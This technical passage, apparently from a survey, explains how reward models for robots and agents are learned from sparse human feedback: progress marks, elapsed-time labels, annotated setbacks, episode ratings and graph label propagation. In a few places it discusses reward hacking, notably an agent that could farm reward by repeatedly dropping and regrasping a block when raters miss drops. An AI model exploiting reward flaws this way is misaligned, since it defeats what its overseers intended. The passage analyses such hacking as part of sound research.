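A small calculation shows how much missed marks can matter. Suppose raters mark a fraction p of all drops, and the model can't tell which ones they will miss. If d is the fall in utility at a drop, the average loss for a pair of moments on either side of it is

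−p ln sigmoid(d) + (1 − p) C d².

With C = 1, for example, the best d is about 1.1 if raters mark 90% of drops but only about 0.22 if they mark half. If they marked every drop, the formula would not limit d. The learned size of a setback therefore depends on how reliably raters notice it, and the reward model may penalize a subtle but serious mistake less than an obvious but trivial one.

### Reward as a change in utility

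Like the interpolated marks in the previous section, utility would encourage the agent to linger if it served directly as the reward. Abramson and colleagues instead use the change in utility from one step to the next:

r(t) = U(t+1) − U(t).

Suppose the utility is 1 while the arm holds the block and 0 otherwise. The arm reaches for the block, grasps it, carries it, drops it and picks it up again:

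| Step | Change in utility | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reach for the block | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| Grasp it | 0 → 1 | 1 |
| Carry it | 1 → 1 | 0 |
| Drop it | 1 → 0 | −1 |
| Grasp it again | 0 → 1 | 1 |

The utility trace is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, and the rewards sum to 1. An arm that grasped the block once and kept hold of it would also get 1, so dropping and regrasping the block adds no reward. In any trace, the rewards sum to the last utility minus the first, because each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once.

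With the team's discount factor of 0.96, the five rewards are worth 0.96 − 0.885 + 0.849, or about 0.92, while a single lasting grasp is worth 0.96. Discounting therefore slightly penalizes dropping the block, which is probably what most people would want.

But the cancellation depends on the model giving the second grasp the same utility as the first. The model reads the whole episode so far, so it could give a higher utility to a block that the arm has picked up twice. This may happen if raters tend to mark grasps and overlook drops, and the agent could then earn extra reward by repeatedly dropping the block and picking it up again.

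Abramson and colleagues also trained a model to predict the marks directly and used its predicted +1s and −1s as rewards. Agents trained on these rewards did better than those trained only to imitate people, but significantly worse than those trained on changes in utility. One possible reason is that predicted marks have no built-in tendency to cancel, although the experiment didn't test this.

### Five million marks

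People, rather than a simulated rater, made the marks. The team collected 5,104,000 of them on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per five-minute episode. Most episodes had only one rater. The marks were sparse, with one every 21 seconds on average, but the episodes amount to some 30,000 hours of recordings, so the label budget was large.

The reward model also learned to imitate human players and trained on examples of bad behaviour. The training program created these examples for about a third of the episodes, for instance by swapping the instruction for one from another episode, so they required no further human work.

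The agent first learned to imitate people, then continued to learn by imitation and reinforcement together. In live five-minute sessions, the people giving the instructions judged 89% of interactions successful, about 93% of the rate for human players in the same role. An agent trained only by imitation did significantly worse. On a scripted test of putting one object next to another, the reward model roughly doubled the success rate. Gains were much smaller for answering questions than for moving things.

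These results are good evidence that progress marks can train a useful reward model for open-ended tasks, where writing a reward by hand is hardly possible. They don't show how few marks would have been enough, because the team didn't measure how performance depends on the amount of feedback. A separate experiment on building towers used another 121,000 episodes over two rounds, and by the second round the agent scored better than people at that task.

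The researchers worried that their method might produce short-sighted agents, because raters may favour changes that are easy to judge. Every mark counts equally, so an agent may avoid an action that raters have often marked as a setback, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. This could happen with the raters' instructions, which gave picking up anything other than the orange duck as an example of a negative event. If a box is on top of the duck, the agent has to pick up the box first.

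### Elapsed time as a free progress label

A much cheaper approach needs no marks at all. If a recorded run ends in success, a program can label each moment with the fraction of the run that has passed:

y(t) = (t − start) / (finish − start).

In a successful 20-second run, the frame at 5 seconds gets a progress label of 0.25 and the frame at 15 seconds gets 0.75. A rule assigns these pseudo-labels from the elapsed time, so a person only has to judge whether the run succeeded. Many recent reward models for robots learn from such labels because collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations.

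The rule assumes the robot makes steady progress. Suppose the arm in the 20-second run drops the block at 12 seconds and picks it up again at 16. The frame at 11 seconds, when the arm is holding the block, gets 0.55. The frame at 14 seconds, when the block is on the table, gets 0.70, so the model learns that dropping the block is an improvement. The labels also depend on speed, even in a flawless run. A grasp at 5 seconds gets 0.25 if the run takes 20 seconds and 0.5 if it takes 10.

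The consequences are worse when the model scores a policy that is still learning, because it often fails. A model that has learned little more than to raise its score as time passes will reward an arm for sweeping a cloth across a table even if the stain remains. It will also keep rewarding an arm that has knocked over the shelf it just filled. In both cases the motion looks like the middle or end of a successful run.

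Some researchers create examples of lost progress by playing successful recordings backwards. This takes little effort but is unrealistic, because a reversed video of an arm lifting a block shows the arm lowering it, whereas in a real setback the block slips and falls. Reversal also can't produce situations absent from the successful runs, such as a cup lying on its side behind the stove.

### Testing scores on runs that go wrong

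In their November 2026 survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues tested how far current models confuse progress with time. They collected 1,117 videos of real robots carrying out 52 tasks. People marked, frame by frame, when each part of a task was completed, lost or recovered. A program turned these marks into a score over time that falls when the robot loses something it had achieved, which happens at least once in more than half of the recorded runs.

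The survey compared 27 ways of scoring the videos, including specialised reward models and general-purpose models that can interpret video. A common test, value-order correlation, measures how closely the scores rise with elapsed time in successful runs. The survey also measured how well each model detected setbacks, using an F1 score that combines the share of predicted setbacks that were real with the share of real setbacks that the model predicted. As a control, it included a baseline whose scores depend only on elapsed time.

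| Scorer | Correlation with time in successful runs | F1 for detecting setbacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clock only | 1.000 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.072 |
| PRIMO-R1-7B | 0.828 | 0.154 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.214 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.459 | 0.235 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.272 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the video in order | 0.898 | 0.366 |

Ratings that simply rise with elapsed time get a perfect score on the common test, which measures correlation with time, even though they don't depend on the video and never fall after a setback. A high score is therefore no evidence that a model can tell progress from failure. Liang and colleagues found that when elapsed time and the actual state of the task implied different ratings, nearly two thirds of the scorers followed elapsed time more closely than the task's state in most runs.

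GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had the best F1 for setbacks in this table but still missed about three quarters of them. VLAC-Cut did best among the specialised models that saw one camera view. Its training included real failures and recoveries, yet it too missed most cases in which a robot lost progress it had already made. Putting an object in the wrong place was especially hard to detect, since the grasp, the movement and the release can all look right.

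A model that scores individual steps poorly can still score whole runs well. RoboReward detected the fewest setbacks of the specialised models, but its top-ranked tenth of runs contained about twice as many full successes as a random tenth. It could therefore help a team choose which recordings to train on, even though its step-by-step scores would make a poor reward.

The survey can't show that time labels cause these errors, because the models also differ in size, design and training data. For example, RynnValue learns from timestamps, but with measures to stop it from relying on frame order, and it detects setbacks slightly better than Robometer. Isolating the effect of the labels requires training the same model with and without information about setbacks.

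### Adding annotated setbacks

Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, ran this comparison in October 2026. Their reward model learns from elapsed time in smooth successful runs and from annotated events in the others. Annotators record when an event occurred and which earlier moment to compare it with, but they never say how complete the task is. There are four kinds of event:

- In a stall, progress should stay about level with the moment before it.
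- In a setback with recovery, progress should be lower than both before the loss and after the recovery.
- If a run makes no further progress, later scores should not exceed the last advance.
- In a setback without recovery, progress should be lower than before the loss.

For a setback with recovery, let p be the predicted progress during the loss, a the prediction before it and b the prediction after recovery. The loss is

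max(0, p − min(a, b) + m)²,

where m is a required margin. Suppose a is 0.60, b is 0.55 and m is 0.10. A prediction of 0.65 while the block is on the table gives a loss of (0.65 − 0.55 + 0.10)² = 0.04, and the loss reaches zero when the prediction falls to 0.45. Training changes only p and treats a and b as fixed, so the model can't satisfy the rule by raising the scores before and after the drop.

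Frames used in these comparisons get no time labels, which avoids teaching the model contradictory things. If a successful run has no annotated events, however, Event2Reward trains the model as if progress was steady from start to finish. A drop that annotators missed would therefore count as progress, whereas DeepMind's model would treat it as no change.

The researchers tested the effect on four simulated manipulation tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO. All versions started from the same reward model and differed only in their further training. They measured average success over the whole course of policy learning, so faster learning also raises the result:

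| Labels in further training | Average success during learning |
|---|---:|
| Elapsed time only | 19.6% |
| Elapsed time and comparisons of whole runs | 19.4% |
| Elapsed time and annotated events | 36.7% |

The comparisons of whole runs used the same additional recordings as the events but added nothing here, probably because a comparison doesn't show when the worse run went wrong. When the researchers kept those recordings in training but turned off the loss for events, the result was 19.1%. The gain therefore came from the event labels, not just from the extra recordings.

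Event labels alone weren't enough either. A model trained further on events without time labels ordered 59% of test comparisons correctly, but its scores varied by only 0.002 within a typical run, too little to guide a policy. With both kinds of label, the scores varied by 0.51 and the model ordered 54% of the comparisons correctly, against 42% with time labels only. It still failed on nearly half of these setbacks, so even a modest improvement in detecting them seems to help the policy a good deal.

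To train a policy, Nie and colleagues add γp(t+1) − p(t) to the reward that the task already gives for success, where p(t) is the predicted progress and γ is the discount factor. Including γ makes the added terms cancel under discounting, so if progress counts as zero once the episode is over, their discounted sum is −p(0) whatever the agent does. The terms can therefore speed up learning but can't change which policy is optimal, and the method needs some other way to detect success.

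Bad progress scores can still slow learning. On one group of ten LIBERO tasks, agents guided by Robometer reached 56% success within the step limit, while agents that received a reward only for success reached 66%. Agents trained with Event2Reward reached 76%. Across all 40 tasks, Event2Reward averaged 62.5% success, 18 percentage points higher than the success reward alone, and it beat the best competing method in each group by 10 to 14 points.

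It also did well on real robots. After 30 minutes of training, policies succeeded in 60% of trials on three precise insertion tasks, versus 38% with Robometer and 23% with only the success reward. On three easier tasks, the success rates were 90%, 82% and 67%. Each result comes from three training runs per task, with 20 trials per run.

For each real task, the reward model needed five successful and five flawed runs, and annotating the events in the flawed ones took about one minute of human time. But the team had already trained the model on about 20,000 hours of demonstrations and human videos, and on a collection selected from about 99,000 robot recordings. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, proposed events for this collection. Without seeing these proposals, people annotated each of the 72,592 runs that the team kept, and other reviewers settled the disagreements. In one part of the collection,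 GPT-5.6 Sol and the human annotators chose the same main category for 88% of runs. The reviewers sided with the human annotators in 79% of the runs they examined.

This large annotated collection may have added little to performance. On ten LIBERO tasks, a model that skipped this stage of training but still learned from 20 runs of each task reached 70% success, compared with 72% for the full method. With only four runs per task, the two reached 64% and 67%. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, so a laboratory that can annotate a few flawed runs of its own task might get most of the benefit without the large collection.

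## One rating for a whole episode

Unlike progress marks, a single rating at the end of a run, such as "good" or 7 out of 10, leaves the whole credit assignment problem to the learning algorithm. Suppose the rating y is the sum of the rewards of the T steps:

y = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T).

One rating for a 200-step episode gives one equation with 200 unknowns, since the rewards for all the steps must add up to the rating. If the rating is 1, the reward could be 1 when the block lands in the box and 0 at every other step, or it could equally well be 0.005 at every step. More ratings help only if some states and actions occur in several episodes, so that the equations have unknowns in common.

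### Even spreading and overlapping episodes

The simplest way to turn one rating into rewards for each step is to spread it evenly, so that idle steps get as much reward as decisive ones. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren et al., 2021) describes a version that gives each step the average rating of all the episodes in which it occurred. Decisive steps then get more reward than irrelevant ones, which still get some.

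Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and each episode visits two of them. The rater gives 1 to the episode with A and B, 0 to the one with B and C, and 1 to the one with A and C. The average ratings are 1 for A and 0.5 each for B and C. Halving them, because each episode has two steps, gives rewards of 0.5 for A and 0.25 each for B and C. The episode rated 0 then has a return of 0.5, and the two rated 1 have returns of only 0.75.

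Solving the equations does better:

- A + B = 1
- B + C = 0
- A + C = 1

Adding the three equations and halving the result gives A + B + C = 1. Subtracting each equation from this gives C = 0, A = 1 and B = 0. This gives a value for each state, even though no state was rated individually. The calculation doesn't use the order of the steps, so it doesn't need temporal smoothness. It does assume that an episode's rating is the sum of its states' values and that a state has the same value in every episode.

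With so few ratings, one mistake can change the solution a lot. If the rater wrongly gives the third episode 0, the solution becomes A = 0.5, B = 0.5 and C = −0.5. Without the third episode there is no unique solution, since A = 1 − b, B = b and C = −b fits for any b. Even having as many episodes as states may not be enough for a unique solution. If four episodes visit A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and A, raising A and C and lowering B and D by the same amount leaves every total unchanged. If two states always occur together, no number of ratings can determine their separate values.

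Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, solved the general problem by least squares. Their method picks the rewards whose totals come closest to the scores, with a small penalty on large rewards to settle cases like the one above. They also proved bounds on regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with the best policy. The bounds grow roughly as √K for K episodes, so the guaranteed average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. But they also grow with the number of distinct states and actions, and they assume each score is the actual sum of the rewards, which is much more informative than a person's rating of "good".

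*RUDDER* (2018) introduced return decomposition, in which a model learns to predict an episode's return and divides it among the steps. A robot's camera may never show exactly the same image twice, so a neural network has to replace the list of states. The network can apply what it learned from one image to another only by treating them as similar, so it relies on similarity smoothness, which the three-state example didn't need.

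Adding up predictions for every step of a long episode takes a lot of computation, so Ren and colleagues use a random sample of steps. If they sample 20 steps out of 200, they multiply the sum of the predicted rewards by ten and penalise the squared difference between the result and the episode's rating. This scaled sum equals the full sum on average but varies with the sample, and the variance adds to the expected loss. Training can reduce the variance by making the predicted rewards within an episode more equal. This effect is stronger with smaller samples, which bring the predictions closer to spreading the rating evenly across the steps.

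Reducing the number of unknowns also makes the problem easier. *Latent Reward* (2024) does this by using a language model's knowledge of the task to discard features of the state that shouldn't affect the reward.

### Turning rating classes into a loss

People usually give ratings in classes rather than exact totals. In rating-based reinforcement learning, White and colleagues add up the discounted predicted rewards for each clip and rescale the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. They place the class boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as the rater put in it. If the rater called five of ten clips bad, the upper boundary of "bad" is halfway between the fifth and sixth lowest totals.

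The probability that a clip with total R belongs to the class between boundaries b and b′ is proportional to

exp(−k(R − b)(R − b′)),

where a larger k assumes a less noisy rater. Suppose the boundaries between bad, neutral and good are 0.4 and 0.7, and k is 30. A clip with a total of 0.5 then has an 11% chance of being rated bad, 87% neutral and 2% good. The loss, calculated as for comparisons, is 0.14 if the rater chooses neutral and 3.74 if the rater chooses good. A rating of "good" would therefore push up the predicted rewards throughout the clip.

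With two classes, the formula reduces to sigmoid(k(R − b)), where b is the boundary between them. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the boundary in place of a second clip, so a good-or-bad rating works like a comparison with an imaginary borderline clip.

White and colleagues first tested the method with ratings computed from the true reward. With 1,000 labels for a simulated walker, more classes worked better, and five or six classes beat comparisons. With 2,000 labels for a four-legged figure, two or three classes beat comparisons but more classes did worse, possibly because the simulated rater used evenly spaced bands. When one of the researchers rated clips of a running figure by hand, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight.

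In a 20-person study, policies trained from ratings did about as well as those trained from comparisons, or better, on the two tasks with a known reward. This was partly because rating was faster and both methods had equal time. Results varied a lot between people. One participant's ratings produced a running figure with a final reward below −10, while most runs ended above 20.

These clips lasted only one or two seconds, so the study is weak evidence about rating whole episodes. People also may not judge short clips by their total reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier research which found that people's choices depend more on how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. The 2025 study therefore used simulated comparisons of whole runs, although this made credit assignment harder.

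### What rating classes leave open

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) criticises the loss for treating the classes as unrelated and adds a second model that predicts the rating as a number. The criticism seems overstated, since the boundaries put the classes in order. In the example above, a clip with a total of 0.2 has a loss of 4.2 if the rater calls it neutral and 13.2 if they call it good.

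A more serious problem is that the loss pulls the predicted totals of all clips in a class towards the same value. This value is near the middle of the range for a middle class, and at the end of the scale for the lowest and highest classes. If a barely good clip and an excellent one are in the same class, their predicted totals therefore move closer together. Kharyal and colleagues proved that a person's true reward function doesn't always minimise this loss, even if the ratings contain no mistakes.

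Their alternative draws one trajectory from each class, ranks the trajectories by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between rank and class. If trajectories from classes 1, 2 and 0 get ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. If the ratings contain no errors and the model can represent the true reward, the loss is lowest exactly when the model correctly orders all trajectories from different classes. When people rated two robotic tasks in a study, the method beat White and colleagues' method, although results varied substantially between participants.

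The proof also shows that the order of the ratings only loosely constrains the rewards. In the three-state example, the order requires only that A is worth more than B and more than C, so rewards of 1, 0.9 and −5 would also fit. The exact solution of 1, 0 and 0 depended on treating the ratings as numbers.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, used ratings of whole episodes, most of them 300 steps long. They turned scores from 0 to 10 into comparisons and trusted a comparison more when the scores were further apart. The target probability for the better episode was 0.92 if the scores differed by half a point and 0.99 if they differed by five. Although 300 scores can be combined into 44,850 pairs, the pairs still come from only 300 judgements.

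With scores computed from the true reward, the method matched or beat one that learned from comparisons between clips and received over three times as many labels. However, each comparison covered two 50-step clips, so a person would have watched about the same amount of footage with either method. For a running figure and a button-pressing arm, the learned rewards followed the true ones from step to step, which suggests that episode scores can be divided among steps fairly well on such tasks. About 300 scores from real users were enough to train a good button-pressing policy, but the paper gives the number of users as two in one place and four in another.

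### A guarantee for one score per episode

One can also learn from episode ratings without dividing them. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, studied agents that receive a single good-or-bad label at the end of each episode. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, extended this to K levels. They describe each episode τ by a list of features φ(τ) and assume that the probability of rating i is

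P(y = i) = exp(wᵢ·φ(τ)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·φ(τ)).

The algorithm estimates the weights wᵢ from past ratings. It then chooses a policy that scores high on expected rating plus an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks as episodes accumulate. Elahi and colleagues prove that the regret over N episodes grows only slightly faster than √N.

The guarantee requires known features, known probabilities of moving between states, ratings that follow the formula, and weights no larger than a known bound B. It also requires a matrix of feature differences to be invertible, but the matrix as defined is never invertible, because adding the same vector to every wᵢ leaves all the formula's probabilities unchanged. Setting the weights of one class to zero would remove this redundancy and probably repair the result.

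The bound would still be very loose. It is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix and grows as exp(8B). With four rating levels, B = 1 and an eigenvalue of 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until the agent has completed more than a trillion episodes. Elahi and colleagues replaced the theoretical uncertainty bonus with a much smaller one in their experiments.

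In the experiments, a fitted formula supplied ratings with four or six levels instead of human raters. An agent had 50 moves on an 8 × 8 grid to collect three coins and reach a goal while avoiding a danger cell. The features recorded which coins the agent had collected, so the rating could depend on earlier events that its final position didn't reveal. The agent learned a good policy within 6,000 episodes, but it learned more slowly when some ratings were random.

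### The key and the door

Suppose reaching a door counts as success only if the robot took the key first, and the recorded state contains only the robot's position. At the door, the recorded state is the same with or without the key, so any method that compares states alone must give both cases the same reward, and at least one reward will be wrong. If the correct reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and both cases are equally common, the best compromise is 0.5, and more ratings cannot improve it.

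Dividing episode ratings doesn't solve this. Let K be the reward for visiting the key's location and D the reward for visiting the door:

- Key, then door: K + D = 1
- Door only: D = 0
- Key only: K = 0

These equations contradict each other. The least-squares solution is K = D = 1/3, which rewards the robot for going straight to the door. If the robot visits the door before the key, it fails, even though it visits the same two places as in a successful run. Episodes with the same states but different ratings are therefore a useful warning that the rating may depend on order, although an inconsistent rater would produce them too.

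The history that affects a rating may also be in the rater's mind. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people who judge an experience mainly by its peak and its end. For these raters, the same clumsy movement lowers the rating more at the end of a run than in the middle.

### Reward models with a memory

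Early and colleagues handle such cases with a hidden state hₜ, a summary of what has happened so far:

hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ), with reward R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁).

For the key, h can be 0 until the robot picks it up and 1 afterwards. Nobody labels h. The model learns δ and R together by making the predicted rewards of each episode add up to its rating. This is a form of multiple-instance learning, in which labels belong to groups of items (here, the steps of an episode) rather than to individual items.

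They tested five tasks. In four of them an agent moved around a square for 100 steps and the recorded state was only its position:

- Timer: a treasure zone costs 1 per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 per step afterwards.
- Moving: the treasure zone slides from side to side.
- Key: the treasure pays only after the agent has visited the key zone.
- Charger: the treasure pays more the longer the agent has charged.

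In the fifth task, a simulated spacecraft had to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, take off again and hover. A program computed the exact return of each episode from the true reward. The first four tasks each used 5,000 labelled episodes and the spacecraft task used 9,762, so these experiments don't show whether the method works with few labels.

The following mean squared errors are for the Key task:

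| Reward model | Error in episode return | Error in step reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Memory, predicts the return | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Memory, predicts each step's reward | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Same, with direct access to the current step | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The model in the second row predicts the return of the episode so far and uses the change in that prediction at each step as the reward. It had the lowest error for returns, but its step rewards were almost as poor as those of the model without memory. A project with only episode ratings can check only the middle column, so it could easily choose the wrong model.

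The model in the last row generally led to the best policies. It also passed its hidden state to the agent, which matters because agents trained on the true reward without this information did poorly. On the spacecraft task, only agents trained with this model reliably learned to hover. For this task, however, Early and colleagues reported the reward errors for the best five of ten models. They chose these five by comparing the models' predictions with the true step rewards, which someone working from human ratings couldn't do.

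The researchers swapped labels between episodes to imitate raters' mistakes. On nearly every measure, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the best model did as badly as the memoryless model did with perfect labels. They left out the spacecraft task and ran three repeats. The swaps were also random, unlike a tired rater's errors.

### Dividing the scores of language-model agents

Recent methods for dividing an episode's score are often designed for language-model agents, which complete tasks by writing text and commands. The score usually comes from an automatic check or grader rather than a person, but the problem of dividing it is the same.

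*Every Step Counts* (2026), a method for agents that query databases, gives step t a share γ^(T−t) of the final reward R. It also gives separate rewards for individual steps. Under the γ^(T−t) rule, steps closer to the outcome get more credit. With γ = 0.9, picking up a key 20 steps before reaching the door would earn 12% of the final reward, while an idle step just before reaching the door would earn 90%.

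In *DRACO* (2026), a grader checks the run against a list of criteria and cites the steps relevant to each. The method then divides the episode's credit among the steps according to the criteria they passed or failed, without changing the total, and treats any step the grader never cites as average. The citations supply the information that a single score lacks, so the division is only as accurate as the grader. *TrajEvolve* (2026) classifies each step as necessary or redundant instead of assigning it an exact amount of credit, using the whole trajectory as well as the step. It could therefore classify both the key and the door as necessary.

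*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) proposes using Shapley values to assign credit to parts of a written answer. A part's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding it, taken over every order in which the parts could be added. If the key and the door are each worth 0 alone and 1 together, each gets 0.5 in a successful run. In a run without the key, the door gets 0. Shapley values therefore handle the interaction that the sum could not, but they require scores for incomplete combinations. A reward model can provide these for text, but removing one of a robot's actions would change what happened afterwards.

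*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) keeps the human rater and combines one overall judgement of a conversation with implicit feedback from within it, which gives some evidence about where the conversation went well.

### Putting history into the state

The problem with the key is worse for methods that spread ratings between similar states. If a run with the key gets a high rating, a method that compares only positions will pass that rating on to every run that reaches the door, with or without the key.

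One remedy is to include the relevant history in the state, for example a marker for whether the robot has the key. Ratings then spread only between door visits with the same marker. This requires more ratings, because each marker can double the number of states to tell apart. With three coins, the 64 cells of the grid become up to 512 combinations of position and coins collected. The model can instead learn a hidden state, which avoids choosing the markers by hand, but it has to learn it from the same ratings.

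If nobody knows which earlier events matter, it is safer to apply the rating to the whole episode. The rating can still be used to rank episodes or, as in the experiments of Elahi and colleagues, to make every action in a highly rated episode more likely. Learning will usually be slower, because useless actions in good episodes are reinforced as much as the decisive ones.

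## Spreading ratings across a graph of similar states

Temporal smoothness carries a rating only to other steps of the same run. If nobody rated a run in which a robot arm lifted a block, that run gains nothing from the rating of a similar one. Similarity smoothness is the assumption that similar states and actions earn similar reward, even in different runs. The methods below apply it through a graph that links similar steps. A rating can pass along a series of these links and reach steps that don't closely resemble the rated one.

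### Links between similar steps

Every recorded step, rated or not, is a node in the graph. The link between steps i and j has a weight w_ij, which is high if the steps are similar and close to zero if they aren't. Links can join steps from different trajectories.

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (2003), developed the standard version of this approach for classifying images and text. If each item is a list of numbers, they suggest the weight

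w_ij = exp(−Σ_d (x_id − x_jd)² / σ_d²),

where x_id is the d-th number describing item i and σ_d is a length scale that sets how quickly similarity fades along that dimension. Suppose two steps differ only in the gripper's position, and its length scale is 2 cm. The weight is 0.37 if the positions are 2 cm apart, 0.02 at 4 cm and 0.0001 at 6 cm.

If the length scales are tiny, each step copies its nearest neighbour. If they are huge, all the weights are nearly equal and every unrated step gets roughly the average of all the ratings.

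### From an energy to an average

Zhu and colleagues keep the known labels fixed and choose the others to minimise an energy. With r_i as the reward of step i, it is

E = ½ Σ w_ij (r_i − r_j)²,

where the sum runs over all i and j, and the ½ corrects for counting each pair twice. A pair of similar steps with different rewards adds a lot to the energy, while a pair of dissimilar steps adds almost nothing.

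To find the best reward for an unrated step i, set the derivative of E with respect to r_i to zero:

2 Σ_j w_ij (r_i − r_j) = 0, so r_i = Σ_j w_ij r_j / Σ_j w_ij.

Each unrated step therefore gets the weighted average of its neighbours' rewards. If links join only consecutive steps and have equal weight, this gives the same straight line between two ratings as before.

Some of the neighbours are unrated too, so all the averages have to hold at once. Zhu (2005), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs*, describes a simple way to find them, called label propagation:

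1. Replace every node's value with the weighted average of its neighbours' values.
2. Reset the rated nodes to their ratings.
3. Repeat until the values stop changing.

The inferred reward for an unrated step is also the average rating reached by a random walk that starts there, follows links with probability proportional to their weights, and stops at the first rated step. This average always lies between the lowest and highest ratings.

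### A graph with four steps

Suppose a rater has given step A a 1 and step B a 0, and steps u and v are unrated. Step u has weight 0.6 to A and 0.4 to v. Step v has weight 0.6 to B and 0.4 to u. The averaging rule gives

u = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4v and v = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4u.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives u = 0.6 + 0.16u, so u = 0.6/0.84, or about 0.71, and v is about 0.29. Label propagation gets there in a few rounds if both unrated steps start at 0:

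| Round | u | v |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.240 |
| 4 | 0.696 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0.711 | 0.278 |
| 6 | 0.711 | 0.285 |
| Limit | 0.714 | 0.286 |

A method that copied the most similar rating would give u a 1 and v a 0. The link between u and v pulls these values together, which is an improvement if reward changes gradually from A to B. But if u is a block just inside the box and v is a block on the rim, the copied ratings would be correct.

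Unrated steps are most useful when they show which steps belong together. In one demonstration, Zhu and colleagues arranged 186 points in two interlocking spirals and labelled one point in each. A point far along one spiral may be closer to the labelled point of the other, so copying the nearest label fails. Spreading labels through the graph works because each label passes from point to point along its own spiral. For a robot, the steps in which the gripper holds the block might form a large group, clearly separated from those in which the block lies on the table. One rating could then help estimate reward across the whole group, provided that reward doesn't change much within it.

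### Letting the ratings move

Keeping the ratings fixed makes sense if they are correct. Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, proposed a method in which known labels can also change. Each round computes

F ← αSF + (1 − α)Y,

where Y holds the original labels, F the current scores and S the normalised weights. With α = 0.99, the value in their experiments, 99% of a node's new score comes from its neighbours and 1% from its original label. The result minimises a smoothness energy plus a penalty for moving away from the original labels.

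This penalty also pulls the scores of unlabelled nodes towards zero, because their entries in Y are zero. This does little harm in classification, where only the highest-scoring class matters. For rewards, a missing rating would count as weak evidence of a zero reward, so the penalty should cover only the rated steps.

For doubtful labels, Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest attaching an extra node to each labelled node and moving the label to the extra node. In the four-step graph, suppose A and B each have a link of weight 1 to an extra node that holds their rating. The inferred rewards for A, u, v and B are then 0.87, 0.66, 0.34 and 0.13. A's reward is below its rating of 1 because its neighbour has a lower reward.

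This flexibility is probably worth having with human raters. If a tired rater gives one successful grasp a 0 and many similar grasps a 1, the neighbouring ratings can correct most of the mistake. But the same mechanism would also weaken a correct rating of a rare event, such as the one grasp that crushed the block.

### TRAIN and the choice of distance

*Transductive Reward Inference on Graph* (Qu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes TRAIN, a method that uses label propagation to fill in the missing rewards in a recorded dataset. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the completed data. TRAIN is transductive, so it can't score a new state without adding that state to the graph.

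The main difficulty is deciding which states count as similar. A state contains very different kinds of quantities. For a simulated humanoid, these include joint angles, torso height, hand and foot positions, and several velocities. A single distance over all of them would mostly reflect the quantities that vary most, even if those have little to do with the reward.

TRAIN therefore measures a separate distance for each part of the state and each part of the action. For a state with M parts and an action with N parts, this gives a list ℓ_ij of M + N distances between steps i and j. A learned function f turns the list into one number, and the weight is

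W_ij = exp(−f(ℓ_ij)) / Σ_k exp(−f(ℓ_ik)),

where the sum runs over all steps except i. The weights from each step to all the others add up to 1, and a step has no weight to itself.

To train f, TRAIN predicts each rated step's reward from the other rated steps:

ξ_l = Σ_k W_lk r_k.

It then adjusts f to reduce the average squared difference between ξ_l and the actual rating r_l. The weights used to predict ξ_l need to sum to 1 over the rated steps alone, or every prediction would be too low. Qu and colleagues leave the unrated steps out of this stage because there are so many that they could dominate the training objective.

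For example, suppose the arm is holding the block at step A and has a rating of 1. At step B the joint angles are almost the same but the block is on the table, and the rating is 0. At step C the joint angles are quite different but the arm is holding the block, and the rating is 1. The distances from A are:

| Rated step | Rating | Distance in joint angles | Distance in block position |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
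| B | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| C | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

If f adds the two distances, B and C are equally far from A, so the prediction for A is 0.5. If f ignores the joint angles and multiplies the distance in block position by 3, the unnormalised weights are exp(−3) = 0.05 for B and exp(−0.3) = 0.74 for C. The prediction for A rises to 0.94, and its squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.004. Training to reduce this error over many rated steps can reveal which differences affect the reward.

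Zhu and colleagues had already given every dimension its own length scale and learned these scales from data, so Qu and colleagues' claim that earlier graph methods could consider only one factor at a time seems overstated. But Zhu and colleagues chose the scales that made the inferred labels as close to 0 or 1 as possible. That is reasonable for classes but not for rewards, where 0.5 may be the correct answer. For rewards, it is better to choose the scales that best predict held-out ratings.

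### Solving for all the missing rewards
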